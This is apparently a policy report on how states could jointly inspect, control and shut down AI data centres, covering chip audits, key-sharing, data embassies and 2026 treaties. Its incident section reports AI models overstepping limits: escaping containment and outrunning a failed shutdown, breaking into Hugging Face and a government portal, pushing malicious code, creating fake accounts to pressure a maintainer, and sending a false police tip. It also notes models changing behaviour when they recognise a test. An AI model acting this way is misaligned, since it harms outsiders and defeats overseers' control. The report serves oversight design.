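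Some of the objections also apply to fewer cases than they seem to. An agency could inspect only frontier data centres and ignore most uses of AI. Private ownership need not prevent inspection, since the IAEA already checks privately owned nuclear plants through agreements with their governments. The detection objection is stronger for models than for chips, because anyone can download open-weight models and run them on ordinary computers that nobody monitors. Gomes therefore favours checks built into the chips and an international body that does a similar job to the IAEA without copying its design.

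Political agreement may be harder to achieve than inspections are to carry out. Hatz summarises an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. On this view, an AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers see a similar benefit in restraint. A smaller group of countries could begin without its rivals, but its inspectors would have no access to the countries that worried it most.

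Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that oversight works only if the overseer can evaluate what it oversees. When a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour, even full access to the weights and training logs does not solve the problem.

How much inspectors need to understand an AI model depends on what the treaty requires them to check. They can count chips, compare logs or confirm that an off switch works without understanding the model, but they would need to understand it to certify that State B's purchasing agent will never break into another company's system. Nuclear safeguards provide no method for that kind of certification.

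### Inspecting a facility and running one

The IAEA mostly inspects plants that others run. Belfield would similarly keep the inspecting agency separate from a proposed joint project to train models. A body that did both would have a conflict of interest. It might overlook problems at its own facility to avoid delays, and companies would be reluctant to show their models to inspectors whose colleagues were building a rival one.

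The 1946 Acheson–Lilienthal Report described two advantages of having an international authority both run dangerous nuclear plants and carry out inspections. If only the authority could run such plants, inspectors who found one run by anyone else would know at once that it was illegal, without having to work out its purpose. Staff who ran the plants would also know what to look for during inspections. Both arguments could apply to AI if the treaty banned frontier training outside the joint facility, but they do not explain who would check the authority itself.

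The IAEA owns the uranium at its fuel bank in Kazakhstan and also applies the safeguards there, so it inspects its own material. This conflict of interest matters little because the bank only stores reactor fuel, the material can be weighed, and Kazakhstan keeps its own records. An AI organisation that inspected its own frontier models would require much more trust.

Euratom's arrangement is a better model. The AI organisation could keep detailed accounts and employ its own safety staff, while a separate inspectorate checked the staff's findings and took its own measurements. The inspectorate would need its own budget and staff, and its governing board should include countries that do not use the facility's models. Since the organisation's premises would be inviolable, its founding treaty would have to give the inspectors a standing right to enter.

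Euratom and its member states signed their safeguards agreement together, and the AI organisation and its host states should sign theirs together too. An agreement signed only by the organisation would let inspectors into the joint data centre but not into State B's own data centres, where a stolen copy of the model might be running. State B would probably accept inspections there only if States A and C accepted them in their own data centres.

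## What has been tested of inspection and shutdown at AI facilities

Inspectors with a right to enter the data centre in State B would need a way to find out what its chips were doing, and somebody would need a way to shut the chips down. In 2026 AI companies tried out shutdown systems and resident outside assessors on their own premises. Methods for checking a data centre whose operator might be cheating are less mature, and many are still proposals.

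### Checking what the chips are doing

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways to limit large training runs. One is a global register that tracks each advanced chip from factory to data centre, with checks on buyers and on the chip's location after the sale.

Inspectors could learn a little more from power use than from a register, which only counts chips. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them at full load need roughly 70 megawatts before cooling. With a meter, inspectors could see that a supposedly idle data centre was busy, but chips can draw similar power whether they are training a new model or answering customers. Network traffic distinguishes the two better, because chips that train one large model together have to exchange results constantly. Because large training runs depend on this exchange, Al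 Ramiah and colleagues include a design that would wire chips into fixed groups, so that nobody could easily connect enough of them for a very large run.

Belfield describes a test for individual chips. An auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that doesn't solve its puzzle in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns nothing about the content of the work. If an operator declared 20,000 chips idle but secretly used 2,000 of them, puzzles sent to 29 random chips in that group would have a 95% chance of reaching at least one busy chip (1 − 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.95). If the operator used only 200, the auditor would need about 300 puzzles for the same chance. The test reveals little about chips that the operator admits are busy.

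Inspectors could check training records. The operator would save copies of a model at intervals during training, along with the data used between copies, and inspectors would repeat some of the intervals to see whether they got the same result. If the record has 10,000 intervals and the operator has falsified 100, repeating 300 at random would take 3% of the original run's computation and expose at least one false interval about 95% of the time. If the operator had falsified only ten, the chance would be about 26%.

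Real checks would be more complicated than this arithmetic. Different chips round intermediate results differently, so inspectors would have to tolerate small mismatches, and a careful cheat might keep discrepancies small enough to pass. Inspectors would also need the saved copies of the model, which would give more people a chance to steal the model.

Al Ramiah and colleagues also discuss limits built into the hardware. Chips could stop working after a set amount of computing, require a new licence at intervals to keep running, or shut down automatically when a cluster grew too large. One cluster size they mention is 10²⁰ calculations a second, about what 100,000 H100s can do at full speed. They warn that some of these mechanisms, especially those that require hardware changes, are not ready to deploy. Their paper and Belfield's propose methods but do not test them, so neither gives a measured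 error rate.

### Dividing the keys among members

If the chips need a licence to run, or the stored weights need a key to decrypt them, the members could divide that key so that no government can use it alone. The standard method dates from 1979 and is easiest to explain with a straight line. The key is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, and each member receives one point on the line. Two members can draw the line and find the key, but one member can't, because a line through a single point can cross the axis anywhere.

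With nine members and a threshold of six, the line becomes a curve:

f(x) = k + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Here k is the key and the other five coefficients are random numbers. Member 1 receives the value f(1), member 2 receives f(2), and so on up to f(9). Six members have six equations for six unknowns, so they can solve for k. Five members learn nothing, because every possible k still fits their five values. (Real systems work with remainders after division by a large prime number, which makes this exact.)

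Nine members can form 84 groups of six. If State B, the host, is one of the nine, 28 of those groups exclude it, so its partners could act without it. Any four members can block a decision, because only five remain. The key remains usable if three shares are lost, but not if four are.

Requiring six members to agree makes sense before a new model starts running or anyone copies its weights to another site. It would be a bad way to stop an agent in an emergency at night, so the organisation needs a duty officer who can do that alone. The members could keep a slower check of their own by having to renew the facility's permission to run, say every day. Four members who had lost confidence in the facility could then stop it by withholding their votes, although they could also do so to gain an advantage in an unrelated dispute.

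The members should also avoid assembling the whole key on one computer, since whoever controlled that computer could keep a copy. Related schemes let six members each sign a permission with their own share of the key, and the chips check only the combined signature.

These measures protect stored weights well but a running model much less, because the chips in State B need the weights decrypted. Once six members had approved a run, State B's engineers could try to extract the weights from the machines. If they succeeded, they could run the copy without further permission from anyone. Secure enclaves, protected areas inside a chip, can make extraction harder by keeping the weights encrypted elsewhere in the machine. Belfield suggests auditors check such features for tampering, but a host could take a machine to a laboratory between visits and work on it for months.

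Security was also low to begin with. RAND, an American research organisation, has defined five levels of protection for model weights, the highest of which is meant to withstand attacks by states. Belfield reported in September 2024 that no AI company had reached the third level.

Splitting the running model between States B and C would be a partial remedy, because neither host would have all the weights. But data would then have to cross the border at least once for every word the model produced, which would slow it down. Either host could also stop the model everywhere by cutting the connection.

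### How quickly a company can stop its own models

The best-documented shutdown system is OpenAI's. According to the company's *Control Room*, the system is connected to every job in which a model produces output on OpenAI's research machines, and it halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, attributes the delay to machines storing their permission to run for a short time and continuing until they check it again. If Control Room itself fails, the models stop.

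The 35 seconds begin only once a person or an automatic rule has decided to stop the job, and the whole process can take much longer. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be offline contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the job ran for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

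A month earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had set a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expected staff to pause the activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. By these standards, the alert on 20 September was on time and the stop was about two hours late. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

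OpenAI estimates that monitoring on this scale adds roughly 20% to the computing being monitored, so an AI organisation would need about one extra chip for every five that ran its models.

OpenAI has since moved closer to the hold points that the French regulator uses at ITER. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to staff use and then to release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI's own committees decide whether the evidence is good enough, rather than a regulator as at ITER.

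Managers in State A could have a shutdown switch like OpenAI's for the data centres in States B and C. It should work well if an AI agent misbehaves and both hosts want the agent stopped. If State B wanted the agent to keep running, its engineers could try to remove the software that checks for permission. OpenAI has had no reason to test its system against tampering by the people who control the building.

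### Harm to outsiders in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 resembled the break-in at the company in State D. The most similar was in Australia, where in June an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on a government portal for health insurance statistics. TechSpot reports that the Australian authorities heard about it only in September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records.

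In July, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into parts of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face.

The same month, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute (2026) reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that no harm resulted.

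Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes actions that Claude models took on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In one case, a model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

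| Affected party | Who was running the model | When it happened | Disclosure | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian statistics portal | OpenAI | June | Authorities told in September | No evidence of access to individual patients' records |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI | July | Company's technical report on 26 August | Break-in to some of its systems |
| Software project | UK AI Security Institute | July | Institute's report in October | No harm found |
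| Philadelphia police | Anthropic | July | About two months to detect and report | Police site marked the tip as spam |

These delays matter more to State D than the time it takes to stop a job. State D can't ask State B to intervene until one of them knows what has happened, and the operator usually has the best evidence. The founding treaty should therefore set a deadline for telling both the affected company and its government, perhaps 24 hours from the first credible alert.

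Governments are still working out what companies must report to them. In September 2026, the chair of the UK House of Commons science committee sent the AI minister a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, asking what reporting rules applied to incidents like the one at Hugging Face and whether they were adequate.

In the British case, the model was being run by a tester, not its developer. An inspectorate that tested a joint facility's models could cause the same kind of accident, so the reporting deadline and liability rules should cover inspectors too. Keeping tests offline would reduce the risk, but this would not help with the purchasing agent in State B, which needs internet access to work.

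### Outside assessors inside AI companies

The nearest thing to a resident inspector at an AI company is a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give METR staff access much like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic supplied them with equipment and workspace. Anthropic can require redactions in the team's reports but can't veto them. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR and three other organisations.

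| Arrangement | Access | Publication | Redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February–March 2026 | Each company's most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning | METR published a report | No important redactions beyond those the report notes |
| METR at Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Internal tools, staff and non-public data | METR publishes; no company veto | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |
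| OpenAI's embedded assessors, from November 2026 | An agreed scope for each organisation | Assessors publish independently; OpenAI can ask for delays | OpenAI can remove confidential information |

The pilot's results are in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). For the autumn assessment, METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. It interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data on computing, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

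This access let METR reach conclusions that differed from the company's. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could publish that view but, unlike the French regulator at ITER, had no power to stop anything.

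Readers outside Anthropic had to take much of METR's reasoning on trust because some material was redacted. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk and say where its findings depended on redacted material.

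The redactions soon led Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, to ask Anthropic for the full report. In a letter of 4 December titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) refused on the company's behalf but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter with the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

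A host state that had to negotiate like this after an incident would be in a weak position. The host agreement could instead name the officials in each member state who may read unredacted reports, and let a security-cleared panel settle disputes over what to remove from the public version. State D, a non-member, would still see only the public version unless the treaty gave affected states a right to the relevant parts of the unredacted reports.

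Government testing of private models also depends partly on goodwill. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK AI Security Institute in September. A treaty could make access compulsory at a joint facility, but the inspectors' independence would be harder to arrange. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess, whereas inspectors sent by the member governments would work for the facility's owners.

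Attackers can also steal information through assessors. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key it used for publicly available models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they reached no sensitive information but treated both incidents as near misses. A joint inspectorate that held details of several countries' models would attract more determined attackers, so it should examine the most sensitive material on the facility's own machines and take away only its findings.

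### Testing against a host that wants to cheat

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily cooperated with the monitoring and assessments on their premises. The partners in a multinational facility also need to know what would happen if State B secretly decided not to cooperate.

An exercise before the facility opens could test whether the host can get around its safeguards. A team would play the host, with control of the building, the power supply and the network, and several months to work on the machines. It would try to copy a set of dummy weights, keep a job running after a stop order from State A, and hide 1% of the computing from inspectors who did not know when the cheating would start. The team should include AI chip designers, because a government could recruit them. The exercise would give treaty negotiators success rates and detection times, which the design papers lack.

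Common standards would make the results easier to compare. The UK AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new international technical standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, according to a written parliamentary answer, *USA* (Reed and Elmore, 2026). It is unclear from the answer whether the standards will cover inspection of data centres.

Until someone runs such a test, the partners should assume that State B can copy any model it hosts. They might train and run their most dangerous models only in countries they would trust with the weights, and give other hosts less capable ones.

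## What states have set up for AI and data across borders

Estonia keeps backup copies of government databases, which are among its most sensitive files, in a data embassy in Luxembourg, where the host state could physically reach the servers. The two countries' 2017 agreement is entirely about servers, so it settles some questions that CERN's host agreements leave open.

### Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg

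Estonia chose ten databases for the site, including its court files and its land, business and population registries, according to e-Estonia (2020). It had tried a commercial cloud with Microsoft in 2014 but found it gave Estonia too little control, Euronews (2019) reported. Luxembourg was then charging Estonia €200,000 to €300,000 a year.

The agreement gives Estonia less authority over the site than Siim Sikkut, the Estonian government's chief information officer at the time, claimed when he told Euronews that it was "our territory, our jurisdiction". The full text is in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* (2017), the bill that put the agreement to Luxembourg's parliament.

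| Subject | Article | What the agreement provides |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 2 | Luxembourg leases Estonia a working server room and lets Estonia's authorised representative in |
| Inviolability | 3 | No Luxembourg official may enter without Estonia's approval; the agreement presumes approval in a fire or other emergency that needs immediate protective measures and could endanger safety |
| Protection | 4 | Luxembourg must guard the room as well as it guards its own |
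| Equipment | 5 | Estonia's equipment and licences have immunity from every form of legal process |
| Data | 6 | All data and information systems that Estonia stores there count as its archives, which nobody may search or seize |
| Communications | 6 | Luxembourg may not censor or restrict them, and Estonia may encrypt them |
| Use | 7 | The use of the room must be compatible with the agreement's purpose and international law |
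| Applicable law and disputes | 8 | International and EU law, supplemented by Luxembourg law; three arbitrators settle disputes |
| Termination | 10 | Either state can end the agreement with 24 months' notice |

The agreement does not transfer land to Estonia or replace Luxembourg law with Estonian law inside the room. A burglar who broke in would commit a crime in Luxembourg, and the Luxembourg police would have a duty to stop it. But Luxembourg gave up its power to enter, search and seize, which is roughly what State B gives up in the four-state example. According to the government's notes on the bill, the site is not legally an embassy, and the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations does not apply to it.

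The notes also say that the agreement gives individuals no privileges or immunities. A Luxembourg court could try an Estonian technician for an offence committed in the server room, although the police would need Estonia's approval to collect evidence there.

The host has more duties than CERN's hosts. It must supply the room in full working condition and, according to the notes, meet NATO's standards for physical security. If an emergency interrupts communications, the room gets the same priority as an embassy.

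Article 10 also covers the possibility that Estonia has no recognisable government. Once the agreement has ended, Luxembourg may hand the archives and equipment only to Estonia's authorised representative. If nobody can identify that person, Luxembourg must protect the material as it would its own archives until a legal representative of Estonia collects it. An AI organisation would need a similar rule for its model weights, because its members might dissolve it or disagree over who represents it.

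Luxembourg's parliament approved the agreement in a first vote on 14 November 2017, according to the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi 7185* (2023). Monaco launched a data embassy in Luxembourg in July 2021, according to Luxembourg.public.lu's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*.

### Could a data embassy hold a frontier model?

Terms like Estonia's would protect stored weights from seizure. Article 6 covers "all data and information systems", so there would be no need to establish that weights are documents, as there might be under CERN's 2004 Protocol.

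A running model is a harder case because Article 1 defines the protected equipment as Estonian assets "used for the storage of data and information systems", and chips that run an AI agent do much more than store data. Under the same definition, the two countries' authorities choose the equipment by agreement. A host could therefore refuse AI chips, or accept them only with conditions on their use. This is probably the host's best opportunity to set limits, because it has few later.

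Suppose State B had signed these terms and the agent in its server room broke into the company in State D. Using the room for this would probably breach Article 7, which provides no penalty and does not let the host enter. The emergency exception requires a danger to safety, and losing inventory records does not endanger safety. Cutting the network connection would conflict with the ban on restricting communications, and cutting the power would conflict with the duty to provide a working room. The agreement also has no national security clause like the one Switzerland kept with CERN. State B could ask for arbitration, but each side has two months to name an arbitrator.

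Luxembourg could safely accept these terms because a backup of a land registry poses no risk of attack. A host state that accepted the same terms for a frontier model would have less legal power to stop the model than Switzerland has over CERN's work. The protection for the weights is still worth copying, provided the agreement also includes inspection and a right to halt the system.

### Gulf data hubs

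Luxembourg negotiates its data embassies with one country at a time. Saudi Arabia has proposed a general law for them, the Global AI Hub Law, and its communications regulator published a draft for consultation in April 2025. It describes three kinds of site:

- In a private hub, a foreign government runs a data centre for its own use under its own law. An agreement with Saudi Arabia fixes its privileges and immunities.
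- In an extended hub, a company runs the data centre and can serve other customers. The foreign government's law still applies, again under an agreement between the two governments.
- In a virtual hub, a provider in Saudi Arabia stores customers' data under the law of a foreign state that the Saudi government has approved.

The draft goes further than the Luxembourg agreement because it expressly applies foreign law on the host's territory. That would suit a single country, but an international organisation has no general law of its own on theft, contracts or negligence, so the members of a joint AI facility would have to choose one country's law for the hub or write a good deal of law themselves. The consultation on the draft closed in May 2025, and any enacted version could differ.

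The campus that the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced in May 2025 has a different legal basis. Under the plan, G42, an Emirati technology company, will build 5 gigawatts of data centres in Abu Dhabi, and American companies will operate them. OpenAI and Oracle are to run the first part, a one-gigawatt project called Stargate UAE. Its partners planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026.

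The United States exercises control mainly through export licences for the chips, which can set conditions on security and on who may use them. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and a Saudi company, Humain, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips under strict security and reporting conditions. The United States later relaxed its chip restrictions for the UAE after Emirati support in the conflict with Iran, according to a headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. A host state's access to chips can therefore change with its foreign policy, even if nothing has changed at the data centre.

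| Site | Who controls the chips? | Who provides security? | Who decides on access? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia's data embassy | Estonia owns the equipment | Luxembourg | Estonia | Operating under a treaty |
| Saudi private hub | The foreign government, under the draft | Saudi Arabia outside the site; the agreement would settle the rest | The foreign government | Draft law of April 2025 |
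| US–UAE campus | The companies that own and run the data centres, within US licences | The UAE outside; the operators inside | The American operators, within US licences | First stage planned for 2026 |

The Abu Dhabi campus is not a multinational AI facility as defined here, because the UAE and the United States do not run it through a common body. It does show another way for a foreign state to protect itself. If the UAE seized the site, the United States could stop the supply of chips, spare parts and software updates. Most members of a joint AI organisation would have no such leverage over State B.

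### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed and hosts the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. Its name suggests that it could operate a multinational AI facility. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation.

Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization on 16 July 2026. They included Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more that signed on 30 and 31 July, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania. Xinhua reported that there were 38 founding members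 by 9 November.

A state that has signed the treaty is not yet a member, but it must not undermine the treaty while deciding whether to ratify it. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law who reviewed the agreement's main articles, reports that it takes effect after only three ratifications. China's legislature voted to ratify on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Three days later, the foreign ministry said China was the first state to ratify, which meant two more were needed.

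Nothing in Magliveras's account suggests that WAICO will run an AI system. Article 3 limits it to civilian AI and lists six functions:

- matching supply and demand for AI among the members
- helping countries build up their AI capacity
- aligning strategies, rules and technical standards
- cooperating on research and open-source AI
- promoting global governance of AI alongside the UN's work
- working with other international organisations

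The list does not include training a model, owning chips or inspecting members' data centres. A joint open-source project could still lead to a shared model, and the budget article allows "lawful revenue generated from cooperative projects". Magliveras reads this as allowing WAICO to sell services. The members would then need to settle who owned the chips and what the Chinese authorities could do at a site in China. The terms Magliveras describes cover neither point.

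WAICO has a Council and a Secretariat, and the Council can create other bodies. It decides by consensus if it can. Otherwise, a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, at a meeting that two-thirds of all members attend. If all 38 founders ratified, 26 would have to attend, and 18 votes would be enough if nobody abstained. Magliveras puts the number of votes needed for the original 29 at 13, but two-thirds of a 20-member quorum is 13.3, so it should be 14.

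Because the threshold for entry into force is low, WAICO could be very small at first. If it had three members, two could hold a meeting and take decisions that bind the third. Magliveras worries that this would make WAICO a bilateral arrangement in practice.

Members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on the one used by the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for postal services. WAICO can also take money from companies, individuals and other governments if the Council approves and the money does not distort its purposes. Any state may apply to join, and a member can leave with at least one year's notice.

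Magliveras mentions no clause on immunities. A separate treaty between WAICO and China could still grant immunities, as CERN's host agreements do. Before WAICO ran anything that could harm outsiders, its members would have to decide whether Chinese courts could hear any resulting claims.

### The European Future AI Initiative

Unlike WAICO, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) intends to build AI systems. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland are behind it, and the European Commission supports them. The Élysée describes a lab for research that pays off too slowly for private investors and is too expensive for universities.

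More than €1 billion is to get the lab started. Private partners, including the chipmaker AMD and the German technology company Schwarz Digits, have made a seed commitment of €800 million over five years. Participating countries are "planning" to add access to public computing infrastructure, worth 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years. A GPU-hour is the same as a chip-hour, so the computing would come to:

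100,000,000 ÷ 8,760 hours in a year ≈ 11,400 chips running without pause

If those chips matched an H100 running at 40% of its top speed, a year's allowance would provide about 1.4 × 10²⁶ calculations. That is 14 times the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, so EFAI could train models in the Act's strictest category. EFAI would still be small for a frontier lab. Its chips would draw about 8 megawatts before cooling, compared with 200 megawatts for the first stage in Abu Dhabi. The €1 billion is about 3% of what Petropoulos and colleagues thought a European institution would need in its first three years.

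European governments also have a recent reason to want their own AI lab. In June 2026, users lost access to two Anthropic models after a US export-control decision, as Aerdts (2026), the Dutch state secretary for economic affairs, confirmed to parliament.

EFAI is meant to be open and follow open science. If that includes publishing its models' weights, a host would gain nothing by stealing them, and the partners could worry much less about which country held the chips. But nobody could recall a dangerous model after publication. Before the lab trains its most capable models, the founders will have to decide how open it will be.

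### What kind of body an EDIC is

EFAI's founders plan to run it through a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a type of consortium the EU created in its 2022 decision on the Digital Decade programme. One EDIC, which has its seat in France, already works on AI language technologies.

Founding an EDIC takes much less than founding a treaty organisation:

1. At least three EU member states apply to the Commission, with draft statutes and a description of the project.
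2. The Commission checks the application and consults a committee of member states.
3. The Commission adopts a decision that creates the consortium and gives it legal personality throughout the EU.

National parliaments do not have to ratify anything. The Commission has promised to fast-track approval of EFAI's consortium, which already has the support of more than twice the required number of states.

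Countries outside the EU, international organisations and companies can also join an EDIC, but the member states keep a majority of the votes. This majority matters for EFAI because private partners are supplying most of its starting money. The Commission attends the members' assembly without a vote, but it can veto decisions on work funded by centrally managed EU programmes.

EU law is the first source of law for a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC). Matters it doesn't cover fall under the law of the country where the EDIC has its seat and the consortium's own statutes. That country's law also determines which courts hear claims by outsiders. The host country can treat the EDIC as an international body for VAT, which gives it a tax exemption but no immunity.

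An EDIC is liable for its own debts. Its members are liable only up to what they contributed, unless the statutes make them liable for more, and the EU is not liable at all. So the company in State D would have little trouble suing an EDIC but might have trouble collecting a large award. EFAI's creditors could not take its chips, because these would be part of public computing centres that other bodies own. EFAI's founders could reduce this risk by writing greater liability or an insurance requirement into the statutes, which is far easier to do before the first claim.

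Unlike members of a treaty organisation, members of a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC) cannot negotiate exemptions from EU law. An EDIC is therefore a poor choice for a facility whose members include countries that distrust the EU, because its host state, regulator and highest court would all be European.

### Who controls EuroHPC's supercomputers

EuroHPC, the EU's joint undertaking for supercomputers, already divides control of expensive machines between a European owner and a national host. Its 2021 founding regulation sets the terms for the largest, such as LUMI in Finland and Leonardo in Italy.

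EuroHPC owns each of these computers and pays up to half the cost of buying it. A national computing centre, the hosting entity, provides the building and runs the machine under a hosting agreement. The EU's share of computing time depends on its share of the costs, and the countries that paid the other costs divide the rest. Ownership can pass to the hosting entity once the machine has lost its book value. A state that helps pay therefore knows from the start what it will get and who will keep the hardware, whereas Iran lacked that certainty after it broke with Eurodif.

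EU law governs the hosting agreement, the host country's law covers whatever EU law does not, and the EU's Court of Justice decides disputes. The EU's protocol on privileges and immunities covers joint undertakings, so nobody can seize their property, including the computers, without the Court's permission. The hosting entity is an ordinary national body with no immunity, so local safety and employment rules apply in the machine room.

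EFAI could run on machines like these. LUMI entered service with about 11,900 AI chips, slightly more than EFAI would need running year-round. If EFAI bought or received time on several computers, its weights would pass through several national centres, and staff at each one could try to copy them. EuroHPC's agreements are a good model for sharing chip-hours, but they were designed for scientific computing and do not give the partners a joint way to stop a dangerous model.

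More sites may follow, as the EU has invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories", very large AI data centres, in a €30 billion programme. In *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, Stan (2026) reports that only about €1 billion of the money is committed and that the chips will still be American.

### What governments have asked for

In September 2026, leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission signed the statement in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). By the next day the count was 21 countries, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

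The call asks companies to adopt safety protocols that require testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

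This institution would resemble the IAEA more than CERN because it would check AI systems without operating them. It could also supply a joint facility with outside inspectors. Depending on how it defined deployment, the testing rule could have the same gap as the EU's AI Act for models that a facility uses only internally.

Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa signed both this call and the WAICO agreement, and the UAE signed the call while hosting the American campus. Countries that signed both documents might be acceptable hosts or inspectors to partners who would not trust each other.

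France did not sign in September, but it hosted talks in November that produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The call commits policymakers, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards and tools. It also describes verification and incident reporting as urgent. The call does not create a regulator, but a common framework could give a regulator in State B something like the fixed limits that the French nuclear regulator used at ITER.

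Britain wants to go further during its 2027 G20 presidency. On 30 November the UK Prime Minister's Office proposed a "Manchester Compact". The compact, which has not been adopted, would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September is a set of voluntary commitments by companies. According to Reuters, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An auditor hired under the accord would depend on the company's cooperation for access, much as METR does at Anthropic.

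| Document | Legal duties so far | Stated aims |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia–Luxembourg agreement | Luxembourg must protect the site and stay out; Estonia must use it for the agreed purpose | Secure backups for Estonia |
| WAICO agreement | Signatories must not undermine it; members will owe annual contributions once it is in force | Cooperation, shared standards and help for poorer countries |
| EFAI launch | None for the consortium, which does not exist yet | A European research lab with 100 million GPU-hours a year |
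| September call | None | Mandatory testing, and perhaps an international institution |
| Paris Call | None | A common framework for evaluating models |
| Manchester Compact | None | Human oversight and independent checks |
| White House accord | None; the commitments are voluntary | Safety teams and outside auditors at six companies |

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign the September call. If the United States and China also stayed out of the proposed institution, its inspectors would have no right to visit most of the places where companies train frontier models. States founding a joint facility could still agree in its treaty to admit those inspectors, without waiting for every major power to join the institution.

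## Proposed designs for a jointly run AI facility

Joint facilities more ambitious than the European Future AI Initiative exist only as published designs. These designs describe possible arrangements but don't show whether a host state would honor one once it had a reason to break it.

### One laboratory for the whole world

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed the strictest design in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do most kinds of work as well as people can. A single facility would have a monopoly on advanced AI, and member states would ban all other training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations. Cloud companies would enforce the limit, and members would deny AI chips to countries that did not join.

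Researchers at the facility would begin with models about as capable as the best of 2023 and build more capable ones only after proving these safe. If they could not prove safety, they would stop building and wait for a breakthrough. The paper does not specify who would judge the proof or how members would vote.

One proposal would place the computers in a neutral country such as Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China, and keep them disconnected from the internet. This would give one small state physical control over the world's most capable models. The proposal's fallback, a network of fewer than ten laboratories, would spread that risk but create more sites to guard.

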